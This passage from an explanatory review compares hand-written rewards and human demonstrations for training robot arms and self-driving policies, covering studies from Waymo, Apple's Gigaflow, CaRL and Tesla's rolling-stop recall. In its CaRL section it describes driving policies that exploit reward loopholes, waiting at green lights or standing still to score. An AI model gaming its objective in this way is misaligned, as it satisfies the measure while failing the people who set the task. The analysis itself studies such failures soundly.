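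| Espresso | Every step finished in 200 seconds, with no critical mistake such as a spill | One that spills coffee and one that runs out of time |
| T-shirt or shorts | Folded and stacked in one corner of the table within 200 seconds | One that brushes against a bystander and one that keeps clear |

Such short rules are easy to change. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues started with a policy that often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They added to the rule a requirement that the collar face up, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

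A human rater can also mark an attempt as failed for a reason that nobody wrote down. For *π\*0.6*, raters judged several aspects of quality, which the team combined into one label. HIL-SERL's classifier uses only the current camera images, so it cannot account for something the robot knocked over earlier and out of view. Neither a rater nor a camera can reliably detect force, as the experiment with the simulated itch-scratching robot showed.

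Two labels are also too few to rank failures. The reward for *π\*0.6* applies the same penalty, C_fail, to a spill and to running out of time. A robot about to miss the deadline therefore receives no extra penalty if it hurries and causes a spill. Amin and colleagues do not report this behaviour, but running out of time caused most of the failures in box assembly, so robots are commonly close to missing the deadline.

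Demonstrations fill some of these gaps, because people handle objects gently without being told to. Reinforcement learning can undo this by making the robot faster. HIL-SERL's policies finished in a little over half the time of the imitation policies. If an arm saves that time by moving 1.8 times as fast, rather than by hesitating less, it hits anything in its way with about 3.2 times the energy. Demonstrations can also leave gaps of their own. If nobody walked past during the recordings, they contain no example of giving way to a person.

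Practice is also unlikely to reveal rare harms. If a robot touches a bystander once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 55% chance that it will touch none in 600 attempts. Even if it did touch one, the label would not reflect the contact unless the rule mentioned it.

Luo and colleagues handled force with a low-level controller instead of the reward. The controller limited the commands that reached the arm so that the robot could explore safely. After the robot had assembled the parts of a computer, they turned the computer on and it booted. This is evidence that the robot had not seriously damaged the parts, although the reward did not measure damage.

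The memory-card policy received force readings as an input, but its reward did not use them. An engineer could add a rule that any attempt that exceeds a certain force counts as a failure, but would have to choose the limit. A limit set too low would also fail careful attempts, since the card needs a firm push to go in.

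## Evidence from self-driving cars

Whether a car has arrived is easy to check, but most of what people want from a driver is about how the car behaves on the way. Research teams have tried to capture these preferences both by recording human drivers and by writing rewards by hand, and they have had far more driving experience to work with than any robot arm has had of its tasks. They ran the controlled comparisons of the two methods in simulation. The evidence from public roads consists mainly of recalls, crash reports and company statements.

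### Adding a safety reward to imitation

At Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, started with more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Like DAPG, their method combines reinforcement learning with imitation. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

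The second part is higher when the policy gives the recorded human actions a high probability, and λ sets how much that counts. The written reward R covers only safety:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(d_{\text{edge}} - 1,\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here d_car is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and d_edge is how far the car is inside the edge of the road. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car 40 cm from another vehicle loses 0.6 points at that step, and a car at the edge of the road loses 1.

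The team trained each method on the hardest tenth of the scenes, chosen by a model that predicts collisions and near misses. A test scene counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, unfiltered scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
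| Safety reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and safety reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, adding the safety reward cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitation method. On unfiltered scenes, that imitation method failed slightly less often than the combination of imitation and reward, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. The reward seems to help where recordings are scarce and to add little in ordinary traffic. It also made the car drive less far, which gives it fewer chances to hit anything. In a further test, a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

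The team also sorted 40 failures of each method by type. The combined method clipped objects or left the road 10 times, compared with 24 for imitation alone. But it had seven collisions after entering the wrong lane or merging badly, while imitation had none. The reward covers other vehicles and the road's edge but not lanes, so this pattern would be expected if optimisation pulls a policy away from driving behaviour that it can learn only from the recordings.

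### Practice without human drivers

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human recordings. At Apple, they built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which up to 150 cars, cyclists and pedestrians share a map and one network controls them all. The policy learns to drive among copies of itself, which is called *self-play*. It trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

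The reward has nine terms, which cover reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, forward speed, reversing, crossing a stop line on red, and time. The team had the simulator draw new random weights for each road user instead of looking for the right ones. The policy received these weights as an input, so some cars drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Because a car could not see the others' weights, it had to cope with all of these styles. Someone still has to choose weights when using the finished policy.

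Red lights needed special treatment because discounting makes a reward worth less the longer the car waits for it. Suppose a car decides every 0.3 seconds with a discount factor of 0.99, earns 1 point just beyond the light and loses 0.5 for running it. Running the light is worth 0.5. Waiting 10 seconds is worth 0.72, but waiting a minute is worth only 0.13. The team therefore kept every red light in training to 10 seconds or less, and found that the policy still waited at longer lights in the tests. This solved the practical problem, but the objective still favours running long red lights. The policy stops at them because it was never trained on them, and longer lights in training might have taught it to run them.

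One policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, which builds its scenes from recorded traffic, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.1 for the best rule-based planner. On a benchmark made from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team reviewed them all and judged that the policy could have avoided five. In many of the others, the car was already touching something when the scene began, or a simulated driver swerved into it.

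In a longer test, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared this with human rates of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The two human rates differ by a factor of 33, so the comparison depends heavily on which one is used. More importantly, every other car in the test was a copy of the same policy with weights that put safety first, and traffic on real streets is not that careful.

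*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow with public software, as a step towards driving in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies did not match Gigaflow's performance. The team had changed the training process, so the shortfall does not refute the original result, but it suggests that a long list of reward terms and a great deal of practice are not enough by themselves.

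### Fewer terms and larger batches

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) started with Roach, an earlier system for the CARLA driving simulator, and changed its reward. Roach's original reward adds up scores for matching the speed, position and direction that a rule-based planner would choose.

Some Roach policies learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. If a light is red for 40 seconds and green for 5, a car that never moves gets the full speed reward 89% of the time and can't crash into anything. Most policies stopped doing this during training, but even those slowed down before green lights. Knox and colleagues looked for this kind of loophole in their audit of published driving rewards.

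The CaRL reward pays only for progress along the route:

$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \times \prod_i p_i - T$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 for a lesser fault, such as speeding or discomfort. For example, a car that completes 0.1% of its route while driving 4 km/h over the limit earns 0.05 points instead of 0.1. Serious faults end the attempt, and T also subtracts one point if the fault is a collision or a red-light violation. Completing the whole route without faults earns 100 points, and a car earns nothing while it waits.

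Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with two *mini-batch* sizes (the amount of experience used for each network update). The table gives CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms added together | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, route completion | 21 | 38 |

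The many-term reward worked better with small batches, probably because its extra guidance made learning easier. With large batches, the Roach policies got stuck standing still on many routes, which scored well on the reward's position and direction terms. When each reward is at its best, CaRL leads by only four points, less than the spread between Roach's training runs. CaRL's larger benefit was that it allowed bigger batches and far more data. Its score rose from 31 to 64 when training increased from 10 million to 300 million steps.

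That was slightly above an imitation policy's 62 and below a rule-based planner's 73. Neither figure is much evidence about learning from people, because the imitation policy had copied the rule-based planner, which had advance information about the hazards in each test.

CaRL's reward is also less simple than its formula looks. The full version has six conditions that end an attempt and five kinds of smaller penalty, one of which combines six limits on acceleration and turning. The team included one penalty because policies trained without it ignored lane markings. On nuPlan, where a scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes early, the policy drove aggressively until the team added a bonus for surviving each step.

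The nuPlan results further complicate the case for simplicity. They show that a reward with many terms can work well if training keeps the policy away from easy but useless solutions. The team trained another policy on a reward that added up progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, with the same weights as the benchmark. With twice the training data, the score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1. Standing still would earn a full score on three of those four terms, and in CARLA the same kind of reward made policies worse for that reason. On nuPlan the car starts at the speed of the recorded driver, so it has to drive from the first moment.

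### Why the three results differ

| | Waymo | Gigaflow | CaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Over 160,000 km of recorded human driving, plus practice | 1.6 billion km of self-play | In CARLA, 300 million steps, or about 350 days of driving |
| Other road users in training | Replayed recordings | Copies of the policy | Scripted in CARLA; replayed or rule-based on nuPlan |
| What the written reward covers | Distance from vehicles and road edges | Nine terms with random weights | Route completion, reduced by penalties |
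| Main measure | Collisions and leaving the road within ten seconds | Scores on three benchmarks | CARLA and nuPlan scores |

Waymo's policy did badly when trained on the reward alone, while Gigaflow and CaRL reached high scores without imitation. Much of this difference comes from what the rewards contained. Jaeger and colleagues point out that under Waymo's reward, a car that never moves would be ideal if other drivers reacted to it. The imitation term encouraged progress, and replayed traffic discouraged stopping by driving into the car. Gigaflow and CaRL included progress in the reward. Waymo's experiment shows that two safety terms don't fully describe driving, but it doesn't show that a complete written reward would fail without human recordings.

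More experience helped both teams that used a written reward, but the amounts are hard to compare. CaRL's best nuPlan policy came within a point of Gigaflow's score after a billion steps, compared with Gigaflow's trillion. Gigaflow's total counts every road user's steps separately, and its faster simulator made the total amount of computation similar. Gigaflow's test was also harder because, unlike CaRL, it had not been trained on nuPlan scenes.

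The behaviour of other drivers can change the ranking of methods. In nuPlan's replayed traffic, the best policy trained only by imitation scored 89.6, close to CaRL's 91.3. When other cars reacted, the imitation policy fell to 82.7 and CaRL only to 90.6. CaRL had trained with both kinds of traffic, which probably explains part of its steadiness. The recorded human drive dropped from 96.4 to 82.0, because a recording can't brake when another car does something new. Scoring higher than the recorded human drive in reactive traffic is therefore not evidence of superhuman driving.

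Benchmarks also differ in how they score driving. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting a vehicle. The nuPlan score doesn't penalize running red lights and rewards progress, so running one can raise the score. A policy's rank can therefore change between benchmarks even if its driving doesn't.

Recordings of human driving may still matter for cars that drive among people, because cars trained only with each other can settle on conventions that work among themselves but confuse everyone else. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, and anchors its policies to a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds a small amount of recorded driving for a similar purpose.

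None of the three teams tested its policy on a physical car, unlike Silver and colleagues, who did so in their earlier work on driving styles. Gigaflow-style policies also need precise positions as input, which hardly any on-board sensors can supply, according to *Pictura* (2026). To address this, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a policy on simulated camera views, combining self-play with DAgger-style corrections.

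### The rolling stop

On the road, the clearest case of a car doing the wrong thing on purpose involves a written rule. In October 2020, Tesla released a feature that let cars with its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software pass through some stop signs without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

- the driver had enabled the feature in the settings
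- the car was approaching an intersection where every road has a stop sign
- it was moving at less than 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars nearby
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- visibility was sufficient
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

The car rolled slowly through some empty junctions and otherwise came to a complete stop. The software worked as its designers intended, so the fault lay in the specification. The designers had apparently decided that a slow roll through an empty junction was acceptable, although Motor Authority notes that it breaks the law in most states.

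After two meetings with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Tesla decided in January 2022 to recall 53,822 cars and switch off the feature through a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). However, Tesla acknowledged in its recall report that entering an intersection without stopping may increase the risk of collision.

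The feature had been in use for 15 months, so people outside the company may not check a rule promptly even when it is written down. But once the regulator asked, Tesla could state exactly when the cars would roll and remove the behaviour without retraining anything.

### Unlawful habits in human recordings

A policy trained on human driving could learn to make rolling stops without anyone deciding that it should, because people often slow down at stop signs without halting and behaviour cloning treats what they do as correct. There would be no list of seven conditions, and removing the habit would mean finding the examples in the data, or adding a penalty or an overriding rule.

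The human drivers in the nuPlan recordings regularly crossed red lights and stop signs, so Jaeger and colleagues left out their penalties for both on that dataset. Some of these apparent violations are labeling errors, and the analysis does not separate them from the real ones. The drivers also exceeded speed limits, apparently to make better progress.

Imitation policies do not necessarily speed at the same rate as the drivers they learn from. On nuPlan's speed-limit measure, where 100 is full compliance, the recorded drivers scored 95.9 in replayed traffic. Five of the six imitation policies that Jaeger and colleagues tested scored between 97 and 99. The sixth scored 82, far worse than the drivers, so imitation of their speeding can hardly be the whole explanation for its low score. Drifting into unfamiliar situations is a more likely cause, though the test does not establish this.

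To show that a car on the road had copied an unlawful habit, an investigator would have to find the habit in its training data and rule out both a programmed setting and a perception error. A video of the car breaking the rule is not enough. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the Full Self-Driving beta. Fortune (2023) listed faults that included incomplete stops, driving straight on from turn-only lanes and not always following speed limits. Tesla had already withdrawn its rolling-stop feature, so the incomplete stops probably had another cause. Imitation is one possibility, but so is a perception error.

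### Crash reports and unpublished objectives

More recent cases raise the same difficulty. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. According to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which reproduces a Xinhua news agency report, the regulator was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases, a car ran a red light and hit another vehicle.

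Some owners complained that the software misread traffic lights, and others said it failed to stop fully. Such reports can't show whether perception, training or the objective was at fault. They don't give a failure rate either, because they don't include the distance driven with the software on.

In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA estimates that there are 1,000 of these cars. According to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied three links to videos, and NHTSA has no reports of crashes or injuries from the alleged speeding. It has not decided whether to grant the petition. If the cars do speed, the cause could be as simple as a map that lacks the school's hours.

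The public record contains little detail, even for fatal crashes. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on when a Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey. This does not explain why the car did not stop. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further deaths in federal filings, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn.

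Companies publish some of their methods. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the company trains self-driving trucks with self-play because the most dangerous encounters are so rare that a person can drive for years without meeting a particular one. Waymo's researchers gave the same reason for adding a reward to imitation. They also noted that their method could work with a layer of written rules that overrides unsafe actions from the learned policy. But the software in a company's vehicles may combine imitation, rewards and rules quite differently from the methods in its research papers.

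Companies rarely publish their cars' objectives, so outsiders can seldom trace a failure to one. If a car ran a red light, an investigator with its reward function and logs could check whether running the light scored higher than stopping. For a cloned policy, the investigator would need the training recordings to see what people had done at similar lights.
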